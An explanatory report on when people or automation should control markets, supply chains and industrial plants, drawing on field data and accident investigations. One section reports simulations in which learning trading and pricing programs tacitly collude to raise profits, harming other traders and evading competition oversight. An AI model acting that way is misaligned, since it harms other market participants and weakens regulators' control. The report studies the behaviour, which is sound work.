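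The American circuit breakers stopped the market on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members had helped design and run the system, so they were not neutral, but trading did resume in an orderly way each time. Price bands did less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 halts. Many of these were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its shares by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do this when one of the two had stopped trading.

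### Whether firms can stop their own orders

Halting trading on an exchange is a last resort. Ideally, a firm blocks a bad order before it reaches the market. Since 2010, SEC rules have required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them, but Knight Capital, a trading firm, still lost control of its own software in 2012. European rules also require firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

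In May 2022, such controls at Citigroup stopped only part of a mistaken order. A trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the number into the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. A warning had appeared on the screen, but only the first 18 lines of its 711 messages were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

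The trader was formally in the loop, but the warning had the same fault as the overloaded alarm systems in process plants. A fixed limit on order size would have worked better than asking the person who had just made the mistake to check it.

In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported on the controls of firms that trade with their own money. It found improvements since its previous review in 2018, but also gaps in how some firms documented their tests of algorithms. At some firms, the compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to question the people who built the algorithms. Such a firm may be able to stop a program within a second but have nobody outside the trading team who can tell when to stop it.

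### Algorithms that learn to collude

The mutual fund's program in 2010 followed a rule that a person had written. Newer programs can learn their own strategies through reinforcement learning, by trying different actions and repeating those that earned the most. This could change what it means for a firm to know what its program is doing.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market for goods. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

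*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result in a simulated financial market. A few learning programs were given information about an asset's true value. They learned to trade on it less heavily than they would have if they were competing, so they shared a larger profit and the price was slower to reflect the information.

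The programs came to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too much, and it responded by trading heavily itself, which made restraint the better policy. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs had no such strategy and learned badly. A program that had bad luck when trading heavily seldom tried it again, so it never learned that heavy trading was profitable on average. All the programs made this error and drifted towards caution. Other traders were worse off in both cases, because prices contained less information and trading became more expensive.

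Each firm in such a market would have a program that made money as intended and that the firm could switch off. Competition law in most countries depends on finding an agreement between firms, and a regulator would find none here. The regulator would have less control over the market, even though every firm still controlled its own program.

These results come from simulations in which conditions stay the same, and the programs often need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate. Real markets change faster, and firms use different methods, which should make cooperation harder. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose when two neighbouring rivals both seemed to have adopted pricing software. They inferred adoption from how often the stations changed their prices, and they couldn't see what the software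 had learned.

### Averages and single crashes

The autoquote study averages over 167 trading days without a crash. Its saving of 0.17 basis points was spread over a huge number of trades, while the losses on 6 May fell on a few people. An investor whose shares sold at half their earlier price, in a trade that the exchanges let stand, would need about 29,000 trades of the same size to recover the loss from that saving. The whole benefit of automation is larger, since autoquote was only one of many steps that made trading cheaper. But a market can become cheaper for nearly everyone in nearly every year and also become capable of a new kind of failure, and average spreads would show only the lower cost. Daily closing prices would not show the failure either, since most stocks had recovered by the end of the afternoon.

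The Flash Crash shows that programs can together cause a collapse with no news to justify it, even when most of them work as designed. It can't show how often this will happen, but a similar sudden swing in US Treasury bond prices in October 2014 suggests that it was not unique. It also doesn't prove that people would have done better. Jones (2013) points out in *What do we know about high frequency trading* that in the crashes of 1962 and 1987, when people did most of the trading, intermediaries also bought at first, were overwhelmed and then sold. Jones, who also co-wrote the autoquote study, concludes that fast traders are not unusually destabilising.

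The comparison supports that conclusion for the direction of intermediaries' trades, but the 2010 crash was much faster. The crash of October 1987 lasted a whole trading day, long enough for officials and bankers to telephone one another and argue about closing the market. In 2010 the futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes and was recovering before officials could have agreed on what was happening.

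## Field data from automated ordering and warehouses

Ordering stock is much slower than trading futures. A shop that orders too much may not find out until the goods arrive weeks later, and by then its supplier has also ordered more. Many firms let software place routine orders and allow planners to override it. A supply chain holds its target if customers can get what they want without large stocks building up along the chain.

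### The bullwhip effect

A small change in what customers buy often grows into large swings in orders as it moves up the supply chain from shop to wholesaler to factory. This bullwhip effect is visible in national statistics. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, found that growth in the US output of industrial materials has varied about 1.5 times as much as growth in consumer goods since 1950. Oil and gas drilling fluctuated about three times as much as production.

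Some causes of the effect would remain even if machines placed every order. When a supplier runs short and gives each shop only half of what it orders, a shop that needs 100 boxes has a good reason to order 200. A program designed to keep that one shop stocked might well do the same. Other causes come from human judgment, and automation could remove those.

### Why people order too much

The Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed in the 1960s to teach management, shows how human judgment contributes. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Deliveries take several weeks. Each case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not discuss their decisions, and only the retailer sees what customers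 buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight after that.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

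The same rule, with worse settings, described most players' decisions well:

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·goods on order)

Here α is how strongly the player corrects a shortfall, like the gain of a controller, and β is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, so they behaved as if about two-thirds of the beer they had on order didn't exist.

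Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. A manager who takes everything already on order into account orders 12 extra cases once. If the manager counts only a third of what is on order, he or she orders 12 extra cases in the first week, 8 in the second, and about 5 and 4 in the next two, for a total of 29 before the first delivery arrives. The supplier sees a surge in demand that no customer caused, and may make the same mistake on a larger scale.

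Most players blamed outside events for the swings. They misunderstood what the system was doing even though they had taken part in every decision, so manual control didn't guarantee that they knew its state.

Sterman also replaced the players with a computer that followed the rule fitted to their own decisions. The computer applied the rule more consistently than the players had, which cut costs by about 5%. The best settings for the rule would have cut costs by about 90%. Sterman found those settings by simulating the demand that the players faced, so a firm that doesn't know future demand would probably gain less. Even so, automating the players' existing habits would have achieved far less than improving the rule.

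### How an automatic rule amplifies demand

A program can count every case on order correctly and still amplify swings. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated by how much for a common type of ordering rule. In each period, the program averages demand over the last p periods and multiplies the average by L, which is the delivery time plus one period. The result is the amount the shop should have in stock and on order together. The program then orders whatever customers have just bought, plus any change in that amount:

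order = latest demand + (L/p)·(latest demand − demand that has just dropped out of the average)

If demand varies independently from one period to the next, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is at least

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The ratio is higher if the program also adjusts a safety stock to recent variability.

A hypothetical shop orders weekly, waits a week for delivery and forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks of sales, so L = 2 and p = 5. It normally sells 100 boxes a week, but one week it sells 110. The forecast rises by 2 and the desired stock by 4, so the ordering program orders 114 boxes. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the desired stock falls by 4, and the program orders 96. A deviation of 10 in demand has produced deviations of 14 and 4 in orders. The squares of the order deviations add up to 212, compared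 with 100 for demand, which matches the ratio of 2.12 from the formula.

The effect compounds along a chain. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a set of lecture slides by Simchi-Levi, gives formulas for several stages. The table applies them to a chain of four firms, each with L = 2. It shows the variance of orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, leaving out safety stocks.

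| Forecast based on | First firm's orders | Fourth firm's orders, if all see customer demand | Fourth firm's orders, if each sees only the orders it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 weeks | 2.1 | 9.3 | at least 20.2 |
| Last 20 weeks | 1.2 | 2.1 | at least 2.2 |

Sharing customer data reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't eliminate it, because each firm still reacts to every change in the forecast. In this example, averaging demand over more weeks reduces the effect more than sharing data does. But if demand permanently doubles, as it does in the beer game, a 20-week average takes 20 weeks to catch up, and shelves may be empty in the meantime. Whoever sets the averaging period p must choose between steady orders and a quick response. That choice may affect the chain's stability more than whether a person or a program places the weekly orders.

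### AI agents in the beer game

An engineer can calculate in advance how much a fixed ordering rule will amplify swings in demand, but no formula exists for doing this with an AI agent based on a language model, which may place different orders in identical situations.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each position in the beer game to a separate AI agent, expanding on work they described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. They compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions. Without special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students' average, and agents using the small open model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below it. The best configuration, which added spending limits and shared information, had costs 80% below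 the students' average. Some older models had costs about double the students'.

The averages hide large differences between games. Each model in the table played 30 games of 25 weeks with the same customer demand.

| Agents | Average cost | Cost of worst game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

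The reported savings imply that student teams' costs averaged between 5,900 and 6,900. A firm that switched from an average student team to GPT-5 mini would therefore usually save money but would sometimes pay more. Qwen's worst game was far cheaper than an average student game. Students had bad games too, so comparing the agents' worst games with the student average makes those games look somewhat worse than they should.

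Across games with the same demand and instructions, the retailer's orders barely varied, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and more so in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth in variation "agent bullwhip". It persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. An early order that was slightly too large changed the stocks and backlogs that every later decision depended on.

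Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't help. Long and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a poor ordering policy, since the agents overreacted to backlogs and neglected goods already on order, much as Sterman's players had. A vote can cancel random slips but not a mistake that most answers share, just as extra copies of a flight controller can't correct a design error they share.

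Two other measures worked. Capping each agent's spending at twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst game by 45%. Training a single model on the experience of all four positions worked even better. But when each position had its own model, trained only on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. This matters because the four positions in a real supply chain usually belong to different companies that don't share their costs.

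Other tests had mixed results. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that AI agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, though their orders varied much less than people's. In a test by the company Happily.ai (*AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*), a chain run by Claude Opus 4.8 cost 2.6 times as much as chains run by human teams, and its largest factory order was ten times real demand. The test seems to have been a single game, so it is much weaker evidence than 30 repeated games. But Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Qwen-3 4B, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee steady ordering. Happily.ai gave each station's decision to an isolated sub-agent, which may have contributed to the poor result.

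### When planners correct a forecast

Many firms base their orders on sales forecasts that software produces and staff can adjust. The records are unusually informative because a firm can keep the software's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. At the three non-retail companies, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

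This modest gain was the net effect of helpful and harmful adjustments. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecast, while small ones had little effect or made it worse. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. If staff had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

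Fildes and Goodwin explain the difference between large and small changes by what planners risk. A large change attracts attention if it goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information, such as news of a coming promotion. They often seemed to make small changes to show that they were doing their job. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) suggest that a general bias towards optimism explains the upward errors. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and confirmed that upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of products.

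Adjusting forecasts can also make people feel more in control than they are. Fildes and Goodwin argue that because adjusting takes skill and effort, planners can come to believe they can predict random movements, and then adjust even more. A planner who reviews every forecast is in the loop but may be adding errors to the system.

The retailer's figures looked much worse, with upward adjustments raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often trying to estimate how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, while the software estimated the most likely level. The planners had not defined this new goal, so other managers could easily mistake a cautious stock level for a sales forecast.

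### Experiments with merchants' overrides

More accurate forecasts don't always raise profits, but two field experiments at car-parts retailers measured profits directly. In the first, a software tool recommended removing certain products from stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the company followed the tool's recommendation in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decision in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did worse than the tool for mature and declining products but better for products whose sales were still growing.

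In the second experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) compared full automation with a process in which merchants could adjust the forecast that an inventory algorithm used. On average, the adjustments raised profitability by 4.92%, the opposite of the first experiment's result. The merchants again did especially well with growing products, where their adjustments cut the mean squared forecast error by about 60%. They hardly changed the error for established products.

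The averages may be opposite because merchants intervened at different points. In the first experiment they replaced the tool's decision, while in the second they supplied information and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. A merchant who expects a new part to sell well can raise its forecast without working out how much each store should stock. But the first experiment covered only products the tool had selected for removal, so the type of decision may also explain the difference.

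In an appendix to the second experiment, Kesavan and colleagues work out when a correction makes a forecast less noisy. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2·Cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds variance, Var(η). It improves the forecast only if offsetting the software's errors removes more variance than the adjustment adds, which requires Cov(ε, η) to be below −½·Var(η). In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

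If a merchant's adjustments are typically as large as the software's errors, they improve the forecast only if their correlation with the corrections needed exceeds 0.5. If the adjustments are half as large, the correlation must exceed 0.25. A merchant can therefore have useful information and still make the forecast worse by reacting too strongly to it.

This condition fits the evidence from the experiments and the company forecasts. People improve on the software when they have information it lacks, such as news of a promotion or early signs that a new product is selling. For an established product, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows, so an override mainly adds noise. To decide where to allow overrides, a firm could require planners to record a reason for each one and later check which kinds of reasons led to better forecasts.

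Merchants' attention may matter as well as their information. The 20% of products with the highest gross margins produced about 97% of the net gain from adjustments in the second experiment, and adjustments to some lower-margin products lost money. Merchants may take more care over products that earn more. But these products accounted for about 83% of all gross margin, so they would have produced much of the gain even if merchants had been equally careful with every product.

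### Rare shocks

These experiments are good evidence that overrides caused the differences in average profit, because the retailers compared decisions with and without them over the same period. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of overrides during a strike, a pandemic or a sudden rush to buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic ordering raises profit by 5% in ordinary years but loses a year's profit in a crisis that planners would have handled well. Automatic ordering would then pay off only if such crises happen less than about once every 20 years, and a trial of a few months would probably include none.

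The shock in the beer game is a simple one, in which demand doubles once and stays there. Long and colleagues could choose a sensible spending cap because they knew how much customers would buy. In a real emergency, the same cap might stop a hospital supplier from ordering what its customers need. Someone would have to be able to raise the cap quickly and tell real demand from a run of phantom orders.

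Some rare failures would be easy for a person to spot. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions unsupervised pricing programs that listed a textbook at $23 million and priced thousands of products at one penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Fixed minimum and maximum prices would have prevented both errors without anyone watching every price.

### Warehouses and ports

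Software also controls the movement of goods in robot warehouses and automated container ports. Their operators usually report output, such as orders picked or containers moved per hour, which is a poor measure of control. A port could move fewer containers per hour and still be better controlled if ships left on time more reliably. Better measures would include how much handling times vary, how often staff have to step in, and how long the site takes to recover after a stoppage.

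The layout of a warehouse can also make a takeover harder. Some automated warehouses put each item wherever there is free space and record its location in a database. This uses space well, but if the database is unavailable, even experienced pickers may not know where to look. In a warehouse with a fixed place for each product, staff can keep filling orders from memory and shelf labels, though more slowly. A printed list of locations would help somewhat in the first kind of warehouse, but it would be out of date as soon as the robots moved the stock again.

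## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators study days when people lost control, which make up a small part of the operating data from plants, markets and warehouses. In the four accidents described here, people had between about a minute and five hours to respond.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

A pressurised-water reactor heats water under such high pressure that the water doesn't boil. One tank in the circuit, the pressuriser, contains some steam, which absorbs changes in pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

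At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds and a relief valve opened, both as designed. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out because the signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

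After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which could add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later the operators turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

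No instrument measured the water around the core, so the operators judged the amount by the level in the pressuriser. That level is normally a good guide, but with the valve at the top open and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit, it rose while the total amount of water fell. Their training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could damage the pipes.

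Other readings pointed to the leak. For example, the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the heat seemed normal. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them at one point ran over two and a half hours behind. The leak continued until 6:22 a.m., when someone closed the backup valve. By then water no longer covered the top of the core, and about half the core eventually melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

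The first of the four abilities to fail was knowing the reactor's state. The operators easily took over from the emergency pumps, but they misunderstood the state of the reactor, so taking over caused the damage. The automation had responded correctly, and less human intervention would have saved the core. Designers still had reason to let operators intervene, because emergency pumps sometimes start when the reactor doesn't need them, and someone then has to be able to turn them off.

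Automatically calculating how close the water was to boiling would have been a better remedy. Water's boiling point depends on its pressure, and the operators had readings of both temperature and pressure. Together, these showed within about six minutes that the water was boiling, but no instrument compared them. Within days of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told crews of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. It later required plants to display this margin. Crews could still override the automation, but only on the basis of this margin, which a leaking valve doesn't distort.

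### Milford Haven, 1994

A false indication of a valve's position also misled operators at an oil refinery in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the accident to an electrical storm on the morning of 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down that unit and, over the morning, nearly all the others, but they kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

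The outlet valve on one of the cracker's vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel until liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A drum in front of the flare was there to catch any liquid.

This drum once had an automatic system that emptied it quickly into storage tanks. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains that the refinery had replaced it years earlier with one that slowly returned the liquid to the process, which wasted less product and cost less. According to HSE, nobody had assessed the possible consequences of the change. On the day of the storm, the drum overfilled and liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas. The pipe, weakened by corrosion, broke at a bend, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The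 accident injured 26 people but killed nobody, because very few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

Like the tank with the stuck sensor, the vessel was receiving more liquid than it released. Anyone who compared the flow in with the flow out could have seen this without knowing the valve's position. But the screens showed the plant piece by piece, with no overview, so Marsh recommends displays that include a mass balance.

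The alarms made it harder for the operators to think. According to HSE's full 1997 report, there were 275 in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators on duty had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each one. Under 1999 guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset is manageable and more than 100 is clearly excessive.

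Alarm floods are hard to foresee because each alarm seems reasonable by itself. In a hypothetical plant with 2,000 alarms, each going off independently about once every two weeks, operators hear about six an hour, which they can handle. If a storm disturbs an eighth of the plant's measurements at once, they get 250 alarms within minutes. A designer who tests each alarm separately, or counts alarms in an ordinary week, won't see the problem.

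The crew could no longer tell what state the plant was in, but they could have stopped the cracker at any time in the five hours before the explosion. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. Faster reactions would have made little difference, because the crew had time but lacked a correct explanation of what was happening.

Additional simple automation would probably have prevented the accident. The old pump-out system would have removed liquid from the drum much faster, without anyone needing to find the stuck valve. An automatic trip could have cut off the feed when the vessel became too full, if it had its own sensor and didn't rely on the faulty valve signal. HSE's full report recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on an operator responding to an alarm from the control system, which in practice requires an independent protection layer. Fewer automatic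 alarms would also have helped the operators.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router. This program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

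The router's servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still send orders, but it no longer had the feedback it needed to stop when an order was filled.

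In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

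Technical staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well, although undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a software fault.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, and the SEC (2013) fined it $12 million the following year.

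Within minutes, Knight lost control of its router in three ways: the router no longer held its target, staff didn't know what it was doing, and they didn't stop it. They had the technical means to disconnect it, but according to the SEC, they lacked a procedure for halting the router and clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A stop switch helps only if someone has the authority to use it before anyone knows the cause. Without that authority, staff may reasonably hesitate, because halting a large broker's router interrupts its customers' trading. But a needless halt of a few minutes would very likely have cost Knight far less than $10 million a minute.

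An automatic switch would have avoided this hesitation. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account for which Knight had set a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block orders. The total position reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about one second. Selling what the firm had already bought would then have been a small problem.

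Knight relied on a monitoring tool that someone had to watch because it gave no automatic alerts. The tool didn't display the limits, so the viewer had to remember them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

Knight had also had a warning the year before. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. The firm fixed that particular system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

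### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. They do this mainly through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power, such as a transmission line carrying little current, raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Its staff switched them by hand.

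Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power flows on the Iberian grid oscillated in two separate episodes. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a set of lecture slides, attributes the first to faulty controls at a solar plant. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that operators cut exports to France and connected 11 more transmission lines. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations. The oscillations died away, but each line now carried less current, so the voltage rose.

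A panel of 49 European experts spent ten months investigating what happened next. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, published their briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). It shows that operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected at 12:32. The table combines the briefing's timeline with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the full report.

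| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces supplying 928 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
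| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Two kinds of automation at the power plants drove this sequence. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The plants were not set to respond to voltage, so they kept to this proportion, much as the fund's program in the Flash Crash kept to its share of trading volume.

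Each plant was also set to disconnect when the voltage got too high, to protect its own equipment. But a disconnected plant absorbs nothing, so the voltage rises for all the others. This feedback loop amplifies deviations instead of correcting them. Suppose each megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect another r megawatts. If r is below 1, an initial loss of 500 megawatts grows to a total of 500/(1 − r), which is 1,000 megawatts for r = 0.5 and 5,000 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until every plant has disconnected. The three large losses in the table grew from 355 to 727 to 928 megawatts, which suggests that r was above 1.

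Narrow safety margins probably made r larger. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The panel found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let a spike pass.

Load shedding, the grid's last automatic defence, cuts off some customers when generation falls short so that the rest keep their supply. According to Power Magazine, it worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of power, not excess voltage. Bialek explains that the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off pushed the voltage up further. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours.

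All four abilities failed. Spain's grid didn't hold its voltage. Operators had little information about rooftop solar panels, many of which had also disconnected. Voltage control depended partly on operators switching equipment manually, but they had less than a minute between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the Granada transformer, too little to decide on and carry out the switching. British nuclear guidance, by comparison, allows operators about 30 minutes to respond. Spain's operators also couldn't change the plants' goal that afternoon, because the rules fixed the ratio.

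The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and having plants regulate voltage themselves. Automatic switches might also have disconnected reactors during the oscillations, as the operators did, but could have reconnected them much faster. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that static equipment can't make up for power stations that fail to provide the continuous voltage control the rules require. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power stations, but the panel did find that several conventional ones had fallen short.

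Portugal requires wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically, and it limits its main grid to 420 kilovolts. No Portuguese plant disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well under way. This supports the case for automatic voltage control, although the comparison with Spain isn't a clean experiment, because voltage is a local problem and the disturbance started in Spain.

Some existing automation needed to be slower to act. A plant that waits a little before disconnecting takes a small risk with its own equipment but makes a cascade less likely. Quick disconnection was the right response at the border, however. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that automatic separation kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe.

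### Patterns across the four accidents

In each accident, people took a step that was understandable at the time and made matters worse.

| Accident | Time available | Step that made it worse | Automatic safeguard that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | About two hours | Cutting back the emergency cooling | Present, but operators overrode it |
| Milford Haven | About five hours | Keeping the cracker running | Fast emptying of the drum, removed years earlier |
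| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of unread e-mails | Removing the new code from working servers | A position limit, not linked to the router |
| Iberian blackout | About 80 seconds | Reconnecting lines and disconnecting shunt reactors | Automatic reactor switching, never installed |

Only the Iberian cascade was clearly too fast for people to respond to. The crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven had hours, but their displays kept supporting the wrong explanation. At both plants, the panel showed a valve's commanded position as if it were the actual one. Knight's router had no measurement of the result at all. A system that reports its commands as results can mislead even an attentive operator, and the remedy is to measure what happened separately. The problem depends more on the instruments than on how much is automated.

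Automatic safeguards worked well where they did a simple job that left the system in a safe state. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started on time, and safeguards on the European grid disconnected it from Spain. The safeguards that disconnected Spanish power plants did harm. Their job was also simple, but a plant that leaves the grid to protect itself shifts the problem to its neighbours. When a refinery vessel stops taking in liquid, by contrast, the units around it can usually shut down too. Before automating a shutdown, designers therefore need to check what happens to the rest of the system if many units shut down together.

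These accidents don't support a general rule that people should always, or never, be able to override automation. Operators at Three Mile Island destroyed the reactor by overriding the automation, while nobody at Knight used an override and the firm lost $460 million. Neither group had a clear condition for stepping in. The boiling-point rule later gave reactor operators one, and a position limit would have done the same for Knight's staff.

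### How far accident evidence can be trusted

Investigators study failures, so their files are a biased sample of how people and machines perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators override automatic protection 1,000 times, and that 990 of these overrides are harmless or helpful and ten cause accidents. Every override that investigators examine will have been a mistake, even though 99% did no harm. The same bias works against automation, because a safeguard that acts correctly rarely leads to an inquiry. Most reactor trips, for example, attract little attention because the reactor shuts down safely.

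A little-known near miss before Three Mile Island shows how much an error's outcome affects what people learn from it. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made much the same error as those at Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser seemed full. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the company didn't pass the warning on to other plants in time.

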